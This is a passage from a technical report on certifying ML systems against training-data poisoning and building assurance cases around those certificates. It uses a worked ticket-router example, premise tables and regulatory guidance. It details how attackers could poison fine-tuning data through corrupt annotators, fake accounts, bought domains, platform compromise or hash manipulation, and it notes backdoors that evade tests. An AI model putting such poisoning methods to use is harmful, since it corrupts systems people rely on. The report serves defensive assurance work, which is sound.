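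ETSI also requires developers to release hashes of the model components they share and to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The hashes don't show what went into a model, and the evaluations may miss a backdoor, as ordinary tests did with Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents.

The deploying organisation decides which attackers the claim covers, because it has to answer for the consequences. At the bank, this decision might belong to the head of lending. If the modelling team decided, it might be tempted to choose attackers that its certificate already covers. The head of lending also needs to see the estimated reach of the excluded attackers, since she is accepting the risks they pose. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. It requires developers to tell system operators about threats the developers can't resolve, and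 operators to tell users.

### Premises without an owner

A developer doesn't know who controls each of a million websites, and the bank can't find out how many customers a broker has bribed. Such gaps are common. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for an Israeli security think tank, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly rely on data and models they don't fully control. He advises those responsible for important systems to assume that some poisoning will occur.

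A developer can sometimes get the missing evidence through a contract. The bank's contract with a broker could forbid subcontracting, require the broker to report any change of ownership within a week, and let the bank inspect the logs that show which employee entered each record. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) similarly recommends basing questions and requirements for vendors on the risks in its supply-chain guidance.

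But a contract helps only if the other party has the information. A company that sells web archives can document when it saved a page, but it probably doesn't know who controlled the site at the time. A contract also doesn't prevent a breach. If a broker conceals its new owner, the bank may eventually win damages, but by then it will have trained on the data.

It is often better to make the unknown fact irrelevant. The developer can set a low cap on the total number of web pages, or put them all in a single partition. The premise is then about the developer's own software rather than other people's websites, so data engineering can check and enforce it. The drawback is that most of the models learn little or nothing from the web. For organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data, CISA recommends going further and avoiding such data until some infrastructure exists for establishing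 trust in it.

If neither option is practical, a named person can accept the premise as an assumption. The bank might assume that no broker recruits more than five customers, since each customer would have to commit fraud under their own name. The head of lending's signature would record who decided to rely on this assumption and why, though it wouldn't make the assumption true. The assumption also has to appear in the claim itself, as in "no small broker with at most five accomplices could have changed this decision".

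The person who signs should know how wrong the assumption would have to be before the claim fails. In the bank's calculation, the small broker could make 160 changes alone, and each accomplice added six. If an output had a k of 200, the claim would hold with six accomplices (196 changes) but not with seven (202). The head of lending may find it easier to judge whether seven accomplices are plausible than whether five is the right number.

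### The premise record

A claim may depend on a dozen premises with almost as many owners, so it helps to record them all in the same format. Each record needs six fields.

| Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Statement | One fact, worded so that an observation could show it to be false |
| Number | The value used in the calculation, with its unit |
| Evidence | Where to find the log, code or contract, or the reason for accepting the premise without evidence |
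| Owner | A named person or post, and whom the owner must inform if the premise fails |
| Expiry date | The day the premise lapses unless somebody checks and renews it |
| Cancelling event | Anything that ends the premise at once |

A premise is usable only if a test could disprove it. Anyone can test "The intake system refuses any record beyond a broker's limit" by submitting one record too many, but no single delivery could disprove "Our brokers are reliable." Each limit also needs a unit, because the same limit can be 40 records, 80 training examples or 160 changes. If one team writes "40" and another reads it as 40 changes, the calculated reach will be far too low.

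Expiry dates are most useful where evidence disappears without anybody noticing. Suppose the security team deletes access logs after 90 days and the bank uses a model for two years. For most of that time, nobody could check who had edited the training data. The bank should keep the logs for as long as it uses the model, or let the premise expire when the logs are deleted. If ETSI is right that poisoning is discovered late, the bank is most likely to need the logs long after training.

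A cancelling event may affect only some models. If the bank trains from a frozen copy and later raises a broker's delivery limit, the premise fails for the next copy but still holds for models trained on the old one. If an engineer discovers that the limit never worked, the premise fails for every model that relied on it. The statement should therefore specify which training runs it covers.

When a premise fails for a model in use, its owner tells whoever maintains the security claim. That person withdraws the claim, recalculates the reach and compares it with k again. The bank may keep using the model in the meantime, perhaps with clerks reviewing more applications, but it can't cite the certificate as protection against that attacker until the new comparison supports the claim.

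### What official guidance assigns to whom

Official guidance covers many of these duties but seldom assigns them premise by premise. The NCSC comes closest, recommending in its current principles that every dataset and model should have an owner, ideally someone who helped create it, who ensures that people manage it securely throughout its life. But a dataset's owner can protect the file without knowing that one broker has two IDs, so owning the file doesn't make someone responsible for every premise about its contents.

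The 2022 version of the NCSC's principles included a table of those most relevant to the jobs of machine learning practitioners, senior decision makers and IT security staff. It listed the principles on supply-chain risk for all three groups, so it's unclear who must act when a supplier exceeds its limit. It didn't list the principle on failure modes for senior decision makers, although they are the people most likely to be accepting the remaining risk.

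ETSI divides duties among developers, system operators and data custodians, who control permissions and data integrity. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and the bank holds all three. The division helps the bank deal with outside suppliers, but the bank still has to decide which of its departments owns each premise.

CISA and its partners hold the organisation that uses the data ultimately responsible for ensuring that the data contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. Yet they describe filtering by developers of large general-purpose models as "a best-effort endeavor". A developer that can only do its best needs some upper limit on how much poison might get past its filters, and CISA and its partners don't ask for one. They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. That advice looks doubtful for backdoors, since Souly and colleagues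 found that extra clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

These documents assign duties themselves and use NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a shared vocabulary. The NCSC points developers to it for examples of attacks, ETSI lists it as a reference for assessing threats, and the Australian Signals Directorate maps its own list of risks to it.

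Neither CISA nor ETSI asks for a numerical limit on poisoned data, and the NCSC's principles on supply chains and datasets don't require one either. Some of their recommendations depend on such a number without giving one. ETSI suggests limiting how often outsiders can access a model, partly to stop them from poisoning it quickly, but doesn't set a rate. CISA recommends combining several models because poisoned data may affect only some of them, but doesn't ask how many an attacker could affect. A single limit for every system would make little sense, because the number of changes a vote can withstand varies so much. But an authority could require each developer to state its own limit and show the evidence for it.

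Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act is the only binding law among these texts. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. Under the Act's recitals, the system's provider should take such measures. A bank that builds its own lending model and puts it into service is probably both provider and user.

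These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment. The clause on poisoning contains no number and requires only that the technical solutions be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, the European Commission's analysis of the original proposal, applies the requirement to the AI system as a whole. The bank could therefore use a certificate for its model as part of its evidence, but it would also have to show that its intake, storage and review of applications were secure, and justify its choice of how much poisoning they must withstand.

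## A worked claim and how to challenge it

The company and numbers in this example are invented. The company runs a payment service and uses a classifier to send each support ticket to one of eight teams. A thief who uses stolen accounts would want tickets about payments that customers don't recognize to go to the general feedback team, which takes a week to answer, instead of the fraud team.

The classifier combines the votes of 300 models. All of them start from the same pretrained model, and each trains on its own partition of a set of 60,000 labelled tickets. At a supplier, 600 annotators wrote and labelled 60 sample tickets each. Customers supplied five tickets from each of 4,000 accounts and picked each ticket's topic from a menu. The rest are questions from support forums on 400 web domains, ten from each, labelled with the forum's own headings.

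For simplicity, assume that 90% of test tickets have a k of at least 40, whether the company assigns tickets to partitions one by one or by source. In practice, the company would have to recompute k for each method, because the two methods group tickets differently and so produce different models and votes.

The stated attacker corrupts two annotators, opens 20 accounts and buys three of the 400 domains from their owners.

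| What the attacker controls | Tickets each | Changes per ticket | Reach in changes | Reach in sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 annotators | 60 | 2 | 240 | 2 |
| 20 new accounts | 5 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 domains | 10 | 2 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | | | 400 | 25 |

The annotators and the domains would have supplied genuine tickets without the attack, so each of their tickets counts as a replacement, while each ticket from the new accounts counts only as an insertion.

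If the company hashes each ticket separately, it has to compare 400 changes with a k of 40, and the claim fails. A clearer vote wouldn't help, since 300 partitions can't give a k above 150. If all tickets from one source go to the same partition, each corrupted source can change only one vote, so the company compares 25 sources with a k of 40. The claim then holds, even though the attacker has tampered with the same tickets.

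### Where the claim breaks

If the attacker corrupts two annotators and three domains, a k of 40 covers at most 35 accounts as well. With 36, the attacker has 41 sources and the proof no longer applies.

An attack with 36 accounts might still fail, even if every poisoned model votes as the attacker wants. If the hash spreads sources at random, there is only about a 6% chance that 41 of them land in 41 different partitions. If any of them share a partition, they change at most 40 votes. But an attacker who knows the hash can choose account details that put the sources in separate partitions, so the company shouldn't rely on some of them sharing one.

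The breaking point is easier to judge in money. Suppose the company uses tickets only from accounts that have paid $15 a month for six months. Twenty accounts then cost $1,800 and 36 cost $3,240. Whoever signs the claim has to believe that an attacker willing to spend $1,800 wouldn't spend $3,240, which seems doubtful if a single stolen account can hold more than that.

The supplier is a bigger problem. Two corrupt annotators count as two sources only while the supplier's platform keeps each annotator's work separate. Someone who takes over the platform can rewrite all 36,000 tickets, corrupting all 600 sources at once. A random hash would spread those sources over about 260 of the 300 partitions, which is too many for any vote to withstand. The claim therefore depends on nobody having compromised the platform, and the certificate provides no evidence of that.

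*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* shows this in its notation, which divides a dataset into objects known to be clean and objects that may be poisoned. The guarantee covers changes to the second group only. The paper doesn't discuss annotators or accounts, but a source can be treated as such an object if its partition doesn't depend on any other source. The guarantee assumes that everything the developer puts in the clean group is clean.

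The company could make the claim less dependent on the platform by having each annotator sign tickets with a key that the platform doesn't hold. Whoever controls the platform could still drop tickets, so the company would also have to reject any delivery with fewer than 60 signed tickets per annotator. Alternatively, the company could confine the supplier's data to 15 partitions. Whoever controls the platform could then change at most 15 votes, and adding 20 accounts and three domains would bring the total to 38. But the other 285 models would have only 24,000 tickets between them, about 84 each instead of 200, and k might well fall below 38.

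### The claim in full

Suppose the company makes neither change and excludes the platform from its claim. The wording could be:

> If a ticket has a certified budget of at least 40 sources, the July 2026 ticket router sends it to the same team as it would have without any attack on the router's fine-tuning data. This assumes that all attackers together corrupted at most two of the supplier's annotators, opened at most 20 of the customer accounts and bought at most three of the web domains. A source is one annotator, one account or one domain. The fine-tuning data are the 60,000 tickets that the company collected from 1 January to 30 June 2026. In a July 2026 test, 1,800 of 2,000 tickets (90%) had a budget of at least 40. A person routes any ticket with a smaller budget. The claim excludes attackers who control the supplier's platform, the company's storage or training code, or the pretrained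 model. The router may still choose the wrong team for reasons other than an attack. The claim expires on 30 June 2027 unless the company withdraws it earlier.

"All attackers together" matters because two gangs with 20 accounts each would have 40 between them. The budget applies to each ticket because the 90% is only an average, and the thief's victims may write tickets unlike those in the test.

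Anyone who relies on the claim also needs to know its premises and who is responsible for each one. The excluded attackers are listed here too, because excluding them from the claim doesn't reduce the risk they pose.

| | Premise | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same partition always produces the same model | Code, seeds, repeat runs | Head of modelling |
| 2 | A source's partition depends only on its own identity | Partition code, list of identities | Head of data engineering |
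| 3 | Every ticket carries the identity of its true source | Login records | Head of data engineering |
| 4 | No source can affect another source's tickets or a step that the models share | Processing code | Head of data engineering |
| 5 | At most two annotators work for attackers | Identity and payment checks | Supplier's head of vetting |
| 6 | Attackers opened at most 20 of the accounts | Subscription records, links between accounts | Head of fraud prevention |
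| 7 | Attackers bought at most three of the domains | Ownership records | Head of web collection |
| 8 | Nobody has compromised the supplier's platform | Outside security test, access logs | Supplier's security officer |
| 9 | Nobody has tampered with storage or training code | Access logs, hash of the frozen copy | Company's head of security |
| 10 | The pretrained model is free of relevant poison | Provider's list of sources, hash of the model | Head of procurement |

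The evidence for premises 5 to 7 can make the limits plausible but can't prove them, so the head of support, whose department uses the router, signs for them as assumptions. Each row would become a full premise record, with an expiry date and the events that would cancel it.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in aviation, rail and other fields set out such reasoning in an assurance case. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) quotes a standard definition of an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. A security assurance case makes claims about security.

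Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a common notation that links claims and evidence through arguments. An argument is the inference that connects evidence to a claim, or one claim to another. For the ticket router, the structure is:

- Top claim: the stated attackers can't have changed the routing of a ticket with a budget of at least 40.
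  - Subclaim A: the routing stays the same if at most 40 sources change. The evidence is the 300 votes, the code and the repeat runs.
  - Subclaim B: the stated attackers can change at most 25 sources. The evidence is the list of write paths, the login records and the partition code.
  - Side-claim: A and B count the same kind of source in the same data.

A side-claim is a condition that must hold for the conclusion to follow. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, three activities together show that a developer can take an AI system offline within seven days of detecting a new kind of attack, but only if no time passes between activities.

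The side-claim about the router is just as easy to miss. Suppose the modelling team computes k with each ticket hashed separately and reports 40, while the security team counts sources and reports 25. Both numbers are correct, but the conclusion is false because the two annotators alone could change up to 240 votes.

More evidence doesn't always add much support. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for what a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to belief in a claim C after a first piece, E₁:

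$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

The gain in confidence from E₂ is large when E₂ is much more likely given both E₁ and C than given E₁ alone. Suppose the supplier's identity report leaves the company 80% sure that at most two annotators are corrupt. A second report from the same department would be favourable 99% of the time if at most two are corrupt and 97% of the time if more are, so a favourable report barely raises that 80%. An outside audit would be favourable 95% of the time in the first case but only 20% of the time in the second, so a favourable audit raises the figure to 95%.

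### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why some part of the case might be wrong. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) recommends that developers look for defeaters deliberately, because people who build a case tend to notice what supports it. In this method, a doubt can start out as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone investigates it, the part it concerns counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on that part, up to the top claim.

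Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Suppose the fraud team finds that one payment card pays for 60 of the 4,000 accounts. The card belongs to a firm that bought subscriptions for its staff. The people are real, but the firm's administrator can post from every account, so one corrupt administrator would control 60 sources. The company has to group the 60 accounts as one source before training.

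An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. For example, the supplier's head of vetting may have written the identity report from records that the annotators filled in themselves.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is correct. Suppose the company assigns customers to partitions by hashing their customer numbers, which it issues in order of registration. If the attacker opens account 3,001, the next genuine customer becomes 3,002, and every later customer's number also goes up by one. Nearly all these customers then land in different partitions than they would have without the attack, so one fake account could change most of the 300 models. The votes and the formula are still correct, but k is no longer a count of sources. The company could hash each customer's verified email address instead,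 then retrain and compute k again.

If the investigation shows that a defeater is false, Bloomfield and colleagues call it refuted, but it can stay in the record so that the next reviewer with the same doubt finds the answer. If the investigation confirms the defeater, they call it sustained, and the developer must change the case or the system, or accept the defeater as a residual risk if it's insignificant. The loss of 600 sources is clearly significant, so the company can't accept it as a residual risk and keep a claim that covers the platform. It has to exclude the platform, as the wording above does, or argue separately that the platform is secure.

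One way to search for defeaters is to build a countercase, an assurance case that the top claim is false, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests. For the router, if an attack changed the routing of a ticket with a k of 40, at least 41 votes must have changed. Then the attackers had more than 40 sources, or some source affected more than one model, or something other than a source changed, such as the code or the pretrained model. A reviewer can look for ways each of these could have happened.

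*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording what such a search finds. The form lists the affected part of the case, the event that triggers the problem, who raised it, its status, the remedy and any remaining risk. It also discourages empty doubts. Gohar and colleagues found several defeaters in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". But a form can't prevent defeater hacking, their term for recording many minor doubts and leaving out the serious ones. A file with 50 refuted defeaters about spelling mistakes in tickets and none about the supplier's platform would look thorough but be nearly worthless. Barrett and colleagues recommend involving challengers from outside the developer.

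Probabilities are better for comparing the premises than for deciding whether to rely on the claim. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate a single probability for a seven-part fragment of a case, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. With the router's ten premises, 99% confidence in each gives about 90% overall if they are independent. Few people could honestly claim to be 99% sure that no more than two of 600 strangers are corrupt. The weakest premises here are probably 5, 6 and 8, and training a better ensemble would not make any of them more likely.

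### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer who has the claim, the premise table and access to the system could start with these:

1. Can someone outside the modelling team recompute k for a ticket from the votes, the code and the data?
2. Do k and the reach count the same unit in the same data?
3. Can one source change another source's partition?
4. Did the team choose seeds, settings or the number of partitions after seeing the votes?
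5. What do all the models share, and who can write to it?
6. Can a new source push out an existing one?
7. Who could control many sources at once?
8. How far can each limit rise before the claim fails?
9. Which attackers does the claim exclude, and how much could they change?
10. When did each owner last check the premise, and what would the owner have seen if it had failed?

The proof depends on Question 4. If the team tries 20 sets of seeds and keeps the one with the highest certified share, its choice depends on the whole training set. With the clean set, the team might have chosen other seeds and so trained 300 different models. Levine and Feizi avoided this problem for seeds by using each partition's number as its seed, which leaves no seeds to choose. They wanted different seeds for another reason, to make the models' mistakes less similar.

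For question 5, the reviewer should ask about validation data, which developers often use to decide when to stop training. Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI*, a method for finding threats to machine learning systems, notes that altering even one validation example may be enough to cut training short. If all 300 models use the same validation set to decide when to stop, and that set contains customers' tickets, one customer might change every model's vote.

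The answer to question 6 can overturn the claim by itself. If the company takes tickets from every eligible account, 20 fake accounts change 20 sources. If it takes exactly 4,000 accounts, each fake account also displaces a genuine one, so 40 sources change. Adding two annotators and three domains brings the total to 45, and the claim fails.

The reviewer can also test subclaim A by deleting any 25 sources, retraining the partitions they were in and routing the test tickets again. This takes at most 25 training runs. Every ticket with a k of at least 40 must go to the same team as before. A single exception shows that the company has not built the system the proof describes. A pass is weaker evidence because it covers only one set of deletions, and it doesn't show how many sources an attacker can control.

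### Signs of a bad claim

A reviewer can see some faults before opening any logs. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects defeaters from ten papers, most of them about physical systems such as drones. Several of these defeaters have close counterparts in claims about poisoning.

A k copied from a research paper doesn't carry over to a different pipeline. Levine and Feizi's median of 509 was measured on handwritten digits with 3,000 partitions. If the ticket company quoted it, a reviewer would spot the error at once, because the company's 300 partitions allow a k of at most 150. A copied k of 40 would be harder to spot, so the reviewer should ask to see the votes.

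Another bad sign is a percentage instead of a count. When partitions are assigned by source, k is not a number of tickets, so a percentage of tickets is meaningless. The company might advertise, for example, that its router withstands poisoning of 0.07% of the data, which is 40 out of 60,000 tickets.

A claim may also present a filter as a bound, as in "Our filter removes 99% of malicious tickets", but only a cap on submissions would provide one.

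Expired evidence often looks sound. If the supplier checked its annotators' identities in December 2025 and 200 of the 600 joined the following March, the check misses a third of the people who wrote the data. The reviewer should compare the date of each piece of evidence with both the collection period and today's date.

The most damaging mistake is to count correlated sources as independent. Gohar and colleagues describe a drone's ground station in which one electrical fault causes several failures at once, including the transmitter's. In their later work on defeater cards, a drone combines several sensors for safety, but poor calibration can make the combination amplify errors the sensors share. The 400 forum domains could have the same weakness. If one hosting company runs 50 of them, a single stolen password there could expose all 50 to an attacker, which is more than the budget of 40.

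A very narrow margin is also a warning sign. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a flight judged safe because the forecast gusts are 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18. The proof still holds fully when the reach is exactly 40 and k is 40. But if the reach depends on an estimate of how many accounts a gang might open, and that estimate is one too low, the guarantee is lost.

### When to withdraw the claim

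The company should decide in advance which observations end the claim, because afterwards it will have reasons to explain them away.

| What someone observes | Why the claim can't stand |
|---|---|
| One attacker controlled 36 or more of the accounts | With two annotators and three domains, that is at least 41 sources |
| An outsider could write to the supplier's platform while annotators were working | All 600 annotators' tickets may have changed |
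| Tickets from one source are in two partitions | That source can change two votes |
| A repeat training run produces a different model | The proof requires deterministic training |
| The frozen copy doesn't match its hash | The company no longer knows what data the models used |
| Someone finds a write path that isn't on the list | The reach is unknown until the company has counted that path |
| The provider reports poison in the pretrained model | All 300 models may share it |
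| An owner can't produce the evidence for a premise | Nobody can check whether the premise held |
| A ticket with a k of at least 40 changes team after the company removes 40 or fewer sources and retrains | The code or the calculation contains an error |

Three of these events concern attackers that the claim excludes. The claim would still be literally true, but readers would take it as reassurance about a system that may have been open to a much larger attack.

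If the fraud team links between 21 and 35 accounts to one attacker, the published limit of 20 is too low, but the comparison may still succeed. With 30 accounts, for example, the reach is 35. The company should withdraw the old wording and ask why its estimate was wrong. It can then issue new wording with the higher limit.

Finding poisoned tickets isn't in itself a reason to withdraw the claim. If the supplier catches two annotators who wrote false tickets, and nothing suggests further tampering, the claim covers that attack, and tickets with a k of at least 40 were routed as they would have been without the false tickets. The discovery does raise the question of how many other such annotators the supplier missed. A wrongly routed ticket isn't a reason to withdraw the claim either, because the claim doesn't say that routing is correct.

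The list can't include events that nobody has thought of. Gohar and colleagues raise a similar objection to automatic monitoring of assurance cases, which responds only to triggers specified beforehand. This is one reason to give the claim an end date, when a reviewer must recheck the premises even if nothing seems to have happened.

### Published cases

Three searches of preprints and one of the web found no published assurance case that uses a poisoning certificate. The searches were brief, so such a case may exist.

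The closest example found is the certification of a malware detector in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023). For the training data, the property to certify is the "absence of poisoned samples from the training set". A technique for flagging suspicious samples flagged none, so the data passed. Under this scheme, the data could receive their own certificate, even though the detector as a whole did not prove robust enough for use against attackers.

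Unlike the certificates in this report, that one has no budget and depends entirely on how well the technique recognises poison. Gohar and colleagues would probably classify the inference as arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence for a fault as evidence that there is none.

Other work supplies parts of such a case. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine learning governance, lists DPA among the ways to provide assurance about training. It notes that an auditor would have to inspect the training algorithm itself for provable defences against altered inputs, and the same is true of the router's vote. Mauri and Damiani describe labelled data as failing when "enough" items are deleted, inserted or relabelled, and a certificate could put a number on "enough". *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates that accept both formal proofs and operational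 data as evidence, and the router's claim needs both. The NCSC states that its 2022 principles are not a comprehensive assurance framework, and that complete security against adversaries can never be assured.
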